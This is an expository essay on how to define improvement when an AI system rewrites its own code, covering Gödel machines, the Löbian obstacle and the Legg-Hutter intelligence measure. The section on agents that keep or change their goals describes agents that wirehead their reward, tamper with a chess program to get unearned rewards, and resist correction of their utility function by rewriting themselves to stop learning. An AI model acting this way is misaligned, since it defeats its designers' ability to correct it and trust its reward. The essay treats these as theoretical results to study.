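# What counts as an improvement when a system modifies its own code

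## Why "better" needs a criterion

Self-modification is any change that a computer system makes to its own code, whether or not the system works better afterwards. Early programmers wrote programs that altered their own instructions to save memory, and virus writers use the same technique to evade scanners. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in self-modification because a system might rewrite itself into a better system, which might then do the same again. But "better" has no meaning here without a criterion for comparing two versions. Speed, accuracy, memory use, breadth and safety are all possible criteria, and a change that improves one often worsens another.

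Suppose a program estimates π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside the circle that just fits in it. One line of its source file sets the number of points to 1,000. At the end of each run, the program doubles that number in the file, so the next run uses twice as many points. Each run takes about twice as long as the last, while the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, because error falls with the square root of the number of points. Whether these changes improve the program depends on what the user needs, which the code doesn't specify. A user who wants more digits of π would say the program has improved, but one who needs an answer within a second would disagree after a few runs.

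A program that evaluates its own changes still needs a criterion for the evaluation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a formal self-improving program with three parts. The first runs the program's own source code in a simulator for a limited number of steps, the second (V) evaluates the result, and the third edits the source to get a better evaluation. The program accesses its source in the same way as a quine, which is a program that prints its own text. It carries a description of itself as data, together with instructions that operate on that description. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such programs exist. The theorem requires only that V always finish with an answer, so the construction works whether "better" means shorter running time or smaller error.

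### Three levels of self-modification

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts self-modifying software into three levels. At the lowest, called modification, a program changes its code in a way that "does not produce improvement". His examples are programs that scramble their own code to hinder reverse engineering or hide a virus. An instruction that adds 3 and 1 might become one that subtracts 2 from 6, and the output is still 4. Zhang and colleagues restate this level as change "without necessarily improving performance". Their wording is more useful because it leaves room for the π program and for changes whose merit nobody has yet worked out.

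The middle level is improvement, or weak self-improvement. The standard example is a genetic algorithm, which generates many settings for a program, scores each with a fixed fitness function and breeds from the best. The underlying algorithm changes little, and the gains eventually stop. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then applied to its own source code. It might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, and after a few more passes it would stop changing.

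Recursive self-improvement is the top level, where each version is also better at producing the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies much the same test to current systems, which propose a change, evaluate it and keep it if it succeeds. The defining question is whether the change they keep alters how the next improvement comes about.

Only self-improvement and recursive self-improvement need a standard of "better". Any difference between a program's old and new code is enough to show that it has modified itself, but someone has to rank the two versions to show that it has improved itself. In a genetic algorithm, that ranking comes from a fitness function that a programmer wrote. Recursive self-improvement requires ranking versions by how good they are at producing further versions, and this ranking can differ from the ranking on ordinary tasks.

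Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short "improver" that takes a program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions of the program, and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other tasks. They point out that progress within a run may not be steady, because chance plays a part and an improver that does better on the other tasks may still be worse at rewriting itself.

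### Scores, dominance and acceptance

A criterion is a single respect in which one version can be better or worse than another, such as accuracy or running time. Yampolskiy's list includes solving the same problems faster, using less memory, making fewer errors and finding closer approximations to the best answer. A new algorithm may be faster by a constant factor, or its running time may grow more slowly as problems get larger, which is a deeper gain. But the usual notation for growth rates hides constant factors, so an algorithm with a lower growth rate can still be slower on every problem people actually run. Yampolskiy thinks this type of analysis works well for software with one job and badly for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

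Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, give about the barest definition possible. Write p for the current version and q for the candidate, the modified system that might replace it. Let J be a score that assigns every program a value from some ordered set. Then q is a strict improvement on p if

$$J(q) > J(p).$$

J might be a success rate on a set of tasks or an expected reward. In the main proof, J is 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 for every other program. J need not be computable. The definition requires an ordering of J's values but does not specify where that ordering comes from.

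Earlier formulations have the same gap. Yampolskiy reports one by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in which one program improves on another only with respect to a goal G, which can be any function that assigns a number to each possible output. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) begins with a finite set of programs and a score function that orders them by their ability to generate good future programs. Its worked example simply assigns scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four programs. Under definitions like these, the π program improves at every step if J rewards small error and gets worse at every step if J rewards speed.

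A slightly richer case has a system that solves programming tasks and has written three candidates to replace itself.

| Version | Tasks solved | Time per task | Compared with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (current version) | 60% | 100 seconds | |
| A | 70% | 180 seconds | solves more, slower |
| B | 60% | 50 seconds | solves as many, faster |
| C | 55% | 20 seconds | solves fewer, faster |

If J is the share of tasks solved, only A improves on P, while B ties with it and C is worse. If J is speed, B and C both improve on P, C by much more, and A is worse.

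One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, a definition also given in the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). B solves as many tasks as P in half the time, so B dominates P, and someone who cares only about these two criteria has no reason to keep P. A and C are harder to compare with P. A gains ten percentage points but takes 80 more seconds per task, while C loses five points and saves 80 seconds, so neither dominates P or is dominated by it. Among the four versions, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, meaning that no other version dominates them. P is not Pareto optimal, because B dominates it.

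Dominance can itself serve as J. A version's score is then a pair of numbers, its share of tasks solved and its speed, and one pair is greater than another only when it dominates. Moser and colleagues allow such an ordering, in which some values are not comparable. Under it, B is a strict improvement on P, while A and C are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to P. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* instead uses a total order, in which any two programs are comparable, so anyone who applies it here must already have decided how A ranks against P.

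On the table's two criteria, B is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's claim that "No change is strictly an improvement; it is always a tradeoff." His claim becomes more plausible as criteria are added. If B needs twice the memory of P, for example, it no longer dominates P once memory is a criterion. Adding criteria can't make A or C dominate P, because, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* explains, if each of two options is better than the other on some criterion, no further criterion can change that. Adding criteria can therefore remove dominance, but can create it only between versions that had tied on every criterion.

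The usual way to reach a verdict is to compute a weighted score by multiplying the score on each criterion by a chosen weight and adding the results. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) describes this as the most straightforward way to turn several objectives into one, given a preference among them. A weighted score ranks A and C against P, but changing the weights can reverse the ranking, and people dispute whether anyone can choose the weights without being arbitrary.

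An acceptance rule is the procedure that decides whether a candidate replaces the current version. Moser and colleagues write it as a function V(p, q) that returns 1 to approve the update and 0 to reject it. They keep V separate from J, which represents what people want from the system and may be impossible to compute. V has to finish and return an answer, so in practice it might be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores outputs). In the table, a rule that requires only more solved tasks accepts only A, a rule that requires dominance accepts only B, and a rule that requires only more speed accepts B and C. Whether an accepted candidate is an improvement still depends on J, so a rule can accept a worse candidate and reject a better one.

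### What is compared, by which criteria, and who judges

Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the system has improved itself. They may be comparing different things, applying different criteria, or assuming different judges.

Two versions of a system can be compared by their code or by what the code does. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own source and keeps an archive of variants, with each variant's source code as its genotype and its evaluation outcomes as its phenotype. Disguised viruses show that the code can change while the behaviour stays the same. But "behaviour" can also mean different things. When Moser and colleagues generalise their main theorem, they assume that J depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If B gives exactly the same answers as P, every score of that kind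 gives them the same value. The clearest improvement in the table then no longer counts as one, because these scores ignore running time. A score that counts only the answers that arrive before a deadline would take speed into account.

Faster hardware can also change P's results without any change to its code. On a machine that runs twice as fast, P solves 60% of tasks at 50 seconds each, which matches B's row. Yampolskiy excludes this from recursive self-improvement, arguing that more memory or a faster processor does not make a system any better at improving itself. To qualify, he says, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than just buy more of the type it has.

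In systems built on language models, it is unclear what counts as "the code". Zhang and colleagues distinguish four layers that such a system might change: its prompts, its stored memories and skills, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the scaffolding code that calls the model. STOP changed only the scaffolding, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call it full recursive self-improvement. Over successive rounds of self-improvement, mean performance rose when the improver called GPT-4 but fell when it called the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A claim that scaffolding is "better" therefore probably needs to name the model that the scaffolding calls.

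The word "self" also raises an old puzzle, because if most of the source code is new after a few generations, it isn't obvious what has improved. Yampolskiy suggests thinking of the process as one system creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. This settles what to compare, but it also makes the original system's goals the criterion for improvement.

The judge that applies a criterion need not have chosen it. In STOP, the researchers chose the scoring functions, and the improver called them to rank its own proposals. Mahoney wanted the system to do more of this itself. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, a mailing-list message, quotes him as requiring that the agents who carry out the improvement know what the goal is, how to compute it, and how to test themselves or their offspring for progress towards it. Mahoney therefore did not count human education as recursive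 self-improvement, since the teacher's goals differ from the student's. Goals can also differ between people judging version A. An engineer who wants hard problems solved and a customer who pays by the second will reach opposite verdicts from the same row of the table, and neither will be wrong.

There are five competing views of what J should be. The first uses the system's own goals, as in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 theoretical design, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The second uses a universal measure of intelligence that would apply to any system, whatever its purpose. The third uses results on chosen tasks, as builders of working systems mostly do, and *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) places the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and tests the result, in this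 group. The fourth ranks versions by their capacity to improve further, which I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" depends on. The fifth is that improvement has no single scale, and that for pairs like P and A there may be no fact about which is better until someone says what the system is for.

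## Judging a change by the system's own goals

One option is to define J using the system's own goals. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is according to those goals. A candidate is then an improvement if switching to it raises the system's expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Both the candidate and the current version are judged by the utility function the system has before the change.

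The view's main attraction is that the utility function already settles the trade-offs. Suppose the system has ten hours to work and earns one point for each task it solves. Of the four versions in the table above, P would solve about 216 tasks, A 140, B 432 and C 990, so C is the best even though it fails more often than the others. If the system instead gets one attempt at a single task and loses nothing by being slow, A is the best, with a 70% chance of success, and C is the worst. Both utility functions rank A and C against P, which dominance could not do, and neither ranking requires deciding which version is more intelligent. Memory use, breadth and safety matter only to the extent that they affect the outcomes the function values.

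### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, turned this view into a detailed design. The machine runs for a lifetime of T steps, and its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the complete state of the machine, including its program, and Env is the state of the environment. The reward at step τ is r(τ), and μ is a probability distribution, possibly unknown, over how the environment responds. Only future rewards count, so the value of a change depends on when the machine makes it. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building itself faster hardware because it has proved that doing so will raise its total reward. The same project would be pointless if the machine had only five years left.

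The initial software has two parts. One part deals with the environment, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. It works from axioms that cover six subjects:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state
- which inputs bring rewards, and what computations and actions cost
- what the designer knows about the environment
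- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation
- the machine's initial state, including its whole program
- the utility function

The program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own text.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only in approved ways, such as adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines or recording an observed fact about the machine's state, so every step is valid. The search runs in phases, each with twice the time allowance of the last. Within a phase, each program gets time in proportion to a probability that the designer assigned to it at the start. The searcher therefore runs simple programs early and reaches complicated ones eventually.

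These programs also write proposed changes to the machine's code. The machine carries out a proposed change only after proving a "target theorem" about it. In simplified notation, the theorem is

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1),$$

where t₁ is slightly in the future, to leave time for checking the proof. If the proof is complete before t₁, the machine hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

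The right-hand side of the inequality includes the possibility that a machine that doesn't switch at t₁ will keep searching and adopt something better later. Switching to the candidate therefore has to be better than waiting, not just better than keeping the current version unchanged.

Suppose that the ten hours in the earlier example have just begun, that proof search takes up almost no time, and that further searching would turn up C after one hour. A machine that waits for C would solve about 22 tasks as P in the first hour and 891 as C in the other nine, or 913 in all. Switching now to a copy of B without a proof searcher would yield only 432, so that change is not an improvement, even though B is twice as fast as P. Switching to a copy of B that keeps the searcher, and so also finds C after an hour, would yield 934 and is an improvement.

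### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can write down formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. Under those conditions, any change the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the new code now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. This follows because waiting already includes every change the searcher would go on to find. If one of those changes made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

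Schmidhuber's claim that a change is "globally optimal" is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and, as he points out, the proof searcher the designer chose at the start. A far better program might exist, but if the searcher would need a million years to find it, waiting would not produce it within the machine's lifetime, so its existence doesn't count against the change. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change, since the machine has to pass over any improvement it cannot prove.

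Consistency also seems too weak an assumption, because axioms can be consistent and false. If the axioms describe a lever as rewarding when it actually gives a shock, the machine could prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever all day. The guarantee needs axioms that are true of the world, or at least true wherever the proof relies on them. The same conditions would apply to the introspective program that Zhang and colleagues describe. They claim that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes and therefore inherits the optimality guarantee.

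The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. This could happen if the new function took less computation and led to the same actions.

### Agents that keep or change their goals

Using the old function as the judge is a design decision, and a designer could easily get it wrong. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens under three such decisions. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. They measure the agent's performance by the function it started with, u₁.

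One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to changing its goals |
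|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | present or future | seeks it |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | indifferent |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have then | avoids it |

To illustrate the table with invented numbers, suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a steady reward of r per step has a total value of 10r. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 per step if it plays properly but would average 0.1 after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The hedonistic agent values the change at 10, the highest possible total, and proper play at 5, so it submits the command. The realistic agent values the change at 1 and proper play at 5, so it doesn't. The ignorant agent values both at 5, because it assumes it will go on playing as it does now.

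Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, no policy beats switching to the function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent treats all self-modifications as equal, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its own computer. Designers are likely to build ignorant agents if they assume that actions affect only the outside world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe that assumption as standard in traditional models of rational action, which cleanly separate the agent from its environment.

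The most important theorem for this view is about realistic agents. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by u₁, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way, and its changes are still harmless. A realistic agent will leave its utility function alone, but it might still cheat by tampering with the chess program so that rewards arrive without any wins.

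These results settle whose goals should be used to judge a change. They explain much less about improvement, because a realistic agent that already has an optimal policy cannot raise its expected utility by changing itself. On this view, only a system that falls short of the optimum can improve, for instance one with limited computing time, such as the Gödel machine.

### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to predict how its successor will behave, but if the successor is more capable, the agent usually can't work out each of its choices in advance. It therefore has to trust the successor's way of reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this requirement the Vingean Principle. They take the name from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whose 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* showed why the requirement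 is hard to meet for a system that requires proof. A design "tiles" if each version is content for the next one to have the same design.

Suppose the current version takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action achieves its goal. The candidate follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The current version might try to approve it as follows:

1. The candidate will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
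2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.
3. So every action that the candidate takes will achieve the goal.

The current version can establish the first step by reading the candidate's code. T cannot prove the second step in general, even though the current version relies on T's proofs whenever it acts. If □φ means "T proves φ", the second step has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. T can therefore prove "if T proves that this action works, then it works" only if T can already prove that the action works. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

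The current version therefore cannot use this argument to approve a candidate that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve a candidate that uses a weaker theory, if T can prove the weaker theory is reliable. But that candidate would face the same problem with its own successor, so the system would lose reasoning power with each generation.

The Gödel machine probably has this problem too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small overhead of making the change. A faster searcher is useful partly because it approves later changes sooner. To count that as a benefit, the machine has to prove that the changes its searcher approves will raise utility. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of general proof that its own proofs are sound. The problem doesn't arise for a change whose consequences the machine can work out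 directly.

### Replies to the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a partial solution that still relies on proof but has each version trust its successor's proofs slightly less. They add an unspecified whole number κ to the theory and allow a proved statement to be accepted as true only with κ lowered by one. Every version can then use the same theory. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum post about this device, one participant argues that such an agent can always approve a successor like itself. The participant also distinguishes "meliorizers", which only improve on some fallback policy, from maximizers, which find the best strategy, and treats the maximizer as an unworkable ideal and the meliorizer as an early step towards something better.

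Too much self-trust causes a different problem. A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, a post about a later result, points out that an agent may prove that an action leads to its goal without ever achieving the goal. In the standard example, the procrastination paradox, a system has to press a button at some point. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job for tomorrow. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

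Demski and colleagues use probability instead of proof. They build on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have committed to before learning what situation they were in.

In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and utility depends only on outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that behaves the same way without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this setup unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice and the agent never has to trust a later version of itself.

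Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing that its later choices will follow the same decision rule but not what they will be. Self-modification is still never strictly better, but the proof needs strong assumptions. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and it may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to get a more realistic theorem from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

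The undated working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* loosen the chess-move assumption. An error in the agent's estimate of its future choice carries over into the conclusion without growing, so a small error makes self-modification look only slightly better than it should. The problem would disappear only if the error shrank towards zero as the agent learned.

Like the results of Everitt and colleagues, these theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself. They also assume that only outward behaviour matters, which excludes one of the most common reasons for rewriting code, to get the same answers sooner. The theorems therefore do not yet explain how a system could approve a faster or more capable successor.

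A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling research programme, would rather avoid the obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. That might make the system easier to analyse, but the system could not improve the way it improves. Zhang and colleagues report that builders of working systems have mostly replaced proof with statistical tests.

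Either way, the obstacle is an objection to proof as an acceptance rule, and it leaves expected utility standing as a criterion.

### Where the goals come from

A more serious objection is that someone has to choose the utility function. Schmidhuber lets the designer use any function that can be written formally, such as average performance, worst-case performance or reward per unit of time, and he doesn't argue for any one of them. Everitt and colleagues assume that u₁ captures what people want from the agent, and they list how to define a good utility function as an open question. The function settles the trade-offs in advance only because whoever wrote it already chose them. Telling an engineer to consult the utility function doesn't help her decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, because she is the one who has to write it.

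If a designer gives the system the wrong utility function, judging changes by that function works against her. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its utility function, because the correction makes things worse by its present one. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals over time may rewrite itself to stop learning, to preserve its present goals. It may also stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers expected utility by its current estimate. The agent would count each of these changes as an improvement, or at least as no loss, while its designers would call them failures. Some recent designs revise the evaluator along with the agent, which gives up the fixed standard that made this view attractive.

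Systems with different goals can reach opposite conclusions about the same change, and each could prove that its conclusion is right by its own goal. For example, a system that runs P with the ten-hour goal should switch to C and refuse A, while one with the single-attempt goal should do the reverse.

A defender of the view can accept this, since the view does not depend on having one ranking for all systems. But there is then no answer to which of the two systems has improved more, because their utilities have no common unit. Multiplying every number in one system's utility function by ten would make its gains look ten times larger without changing any of its choices.

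A system with a trivial goal can also improve by becoming less capable. Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting environments" a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". If its task is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, it may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. That deletion meets every condition of the optimality theorem, even though it leaves a machine that can do only one thing and will never improve itself again.

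The defender replies that this verdict is right, because a program whose only job is to press a lever has no use for a theorem prover. Greater capability does help with many other goals. Schmidhuber describes a robot that earns reward in proportion to how long it survives and has to find hidden fuel depots to keep going. Such a robot would benefit from better planning and a better memory for places. In both cases, the goal and the environment determine whether extra capability is useful, so a rise in expected utility is not by itself evidence that a system has become more capable.

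## Judging a change by a universal measure of intelligence

A second view counts a self-modification as an improvement if it makes the system better at reaching goals across a wide range of environments, rather than at reaching one particular goal. An environment is whatever the system acts on and receives observations and rewards from. A program that only has to press a lever can raise its expected utility by deleting its proof searcher, but few people would say that this makes it more intelligent. Under the second view, the deletion is not an improvement, because the program now does badly in almost every environment but its own.

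Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the view its best-known form. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned that sentence into a formula that scores every possible system on the same scale. If the formula works, it supplies the common unit that separate utility functions lack, and J is a system's score. The hard part is combining results from many environments into one number.

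### Why the environments need unequal weights

The obvious method is to count every environment equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all possible functions count equally, every search method performs equally well on average. A search method tries one point after another to find a good value of a function, and it may use the values it has already seen to choose the next point.

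Suppose there are three closed boxes, each containing 0 or 1, and a program has to find a 1 by opening two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whatever the program has already seen, half of the remaining possibilities put a 1 in any given unopened box, so it doesn't matter which box it opens next. Every method succeeds on six of the eight fillings, and a program can't improve on that by rewriting its search rule. The same holds for larger problems. When the aim is to find a maximum, a program that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that descends towards lower ones.

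The theorem requires the numbers of points and possible values to be finite, as they always are on a digital computer. It also requires performance to depend only on the values found, counting only the first visit to each point. Running time therefore does not affect measured performance, and a program that learns to stop trying the same point twice does not score higher for it.

The most important condition here is that all functions count equally, although some unequal weightings give the same result. If each box independently has a 10% chance of containing a 1, every method succeeds 19% of the time. But if the first two boxes always match and all such fillings are equally likely, a method that opens the first and third succeeds three times in four, while one that opens the first two succeeds half the time. Wolpert and Macready add that a pattern's existence alone does not justify preferring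 one method to another. The designer has to know what the pattern is and choose a method that fits it.

So a change to a search method can improve its average performance only under some particular weighting of problems. Legg and Hutter agree, and they replied to critics who cited the theorem that it doesn't apply to their measure, which doesn't weight environments equally. Equal weighting would be impossible anyway, because there are infinitely many environments.

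### The Legg-Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight than complex ones. They define the universal intelligence of a system as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does after each possible history of observations and rewards. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Each environment also includes a goal, because it determines when rewards arrive. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore different environments.

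V is the total reward the policy can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter considered discounting later rewards at a fixed rate instead of capping the total, but decided against it because someone would have to choose the rate, which affects how far ahead a system plans. A system that looks only five moves ahead can manage tic-tac-toe but not chess.

K(μ), the complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It has to be a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. The weight 2 to the power of −K(μ) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

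The measure gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one to act on. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. A measure weighted this way gives higher scores to systems that expect simple patterns.

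A small example with three environments shows how the weights work. The first two come from Legg and Hutter. In the first, a system earns rewards by pressing a different button from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. The third is chess. The scores and program lengths are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

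| Environment | Length | Weight | Current version | Planner | Chess specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.095 |

The planner candidate looks one step further ahead, so it climbs the slide. It is an improvement and also dominates the current version. The chess specialist gains 0.9 at chess and loses only 0.1 at the buttons, but its total falls because the buttons count 128 times as much as chess. If all three environments counted equally, the specialist would have the highest total.

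Legg and Hutter rank real and imaginary programs by their universal measure of intelligence. They give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it would be useless if the rules of chess changed. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher. It scores higher still if it remembers two steps instead of one, and higher again if it plans for the next two rewards instead of only the next. A self-modifying system might make these sorts of changes. The argument for the ranking is informal, though, and a larger table takes longer to fill, so the extra memory could hurt performance in some environments.

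AIXI, a policy Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum score by construction. It treats each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment, updates the probabilities as observations arrive, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute K for every environment.

### The case that the measure is free of human bias

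The score on an ordinary intelligence test depends on which abilities its designers think matter. One test might give more weight to logic puzzles and another to language. Legg and Hutter point out that modern tests such as the Stanford-Binet reduce this problem by covering many kinds of reasoning, but only kinds that people consider important in humans. A computer could also pass such a test with a collection of special-purpose routines and be useless at anything else.

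Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation because they wanted a foundation that no culture or species had chosen. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests that computability is a basic mathematical property and not a human convention. The measure covers every computable environment, so nobody has to decide which abilities to test. It is also absolute, unlike IQ, which compares a person with a population.

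The reference machine is the weak point in this argument, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so changing the machine changes the length of each shortest program by at most the length of a translator. But each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight. If the translators are 100 bits long, the weight could change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

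In the example above, a machine with chess built in might describe the game in 2 bits and the other two environments in as many bits as before. Chess would then have a weight of 1/4. The specialist would score 0.344, the planner 0.153 and the current version 0.131, so the specialist would be the best rewrite available on this machine, even though it was worse than the current version on the first.

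Legg and Hutter say that the relative intelligence of two systems can change with the reference machine, and they suggest using only simple machines. They expected the choice among these to make little difference to highly intelligent systems, but they had no proof, and they reported that nobody had found an elegant way to identify the right machine. It is therefore odd that they also describe the measure as independent of "any subjective criteria".

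### How a reference machine can favour any policy

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. The paper uses a version of the measure that discounts future rewards and covers a slightly larger set of environments. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as desired.

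Their proof uses an environment that punishes disobedience. To make a chosen policy look good, they proceed as follows:

1. They combine all the environments into a single mixture, using the weights from an ordinary reference machine.
2. They define a new environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the system does what the chosen policy would do. The first time the system does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever.
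3. They choose a small number ε and build new weights that give 1/2 to the punishing environment and ε/2 to the original mixture. Every environment still has some weight, as the theory requires.

Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that AIXI uses the new weights. As long as AIXI follows the chosen policy, the punishing environment produces the same observations as the mixture, so AIXI never gets evidence against the punishing environment. It continues to assign a probability of about 99% to losing all future reward if it departs from the policy, and it values a departure at less than 0.01. It will therefore follow the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than that.

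AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own weights. Under the new weights, AIXI acts exactly as the chosen policy does for as many steps as Leike and Hutter choose, and discounting makes the later steps almost worthless, so the chosen policy must score almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior" because the threat of punishment makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

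AIXI can also score near the minimum. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one an AIXI built for an ordinary machine would take, and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, that AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. An AIXI can also score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure if its own machine is a strange one that gives it a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy.

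Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. The formula still gives a definite score once someone has chosen the machine, but their results refute the claim that the score is the same for everyone. That claim was the main reason to prefer the score to a utility function.

### Why no change is an improvement everywhere

Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to drop the weights and treat each environment as a separate criterion. A candidate is then an improvement only if it dominates the current version.

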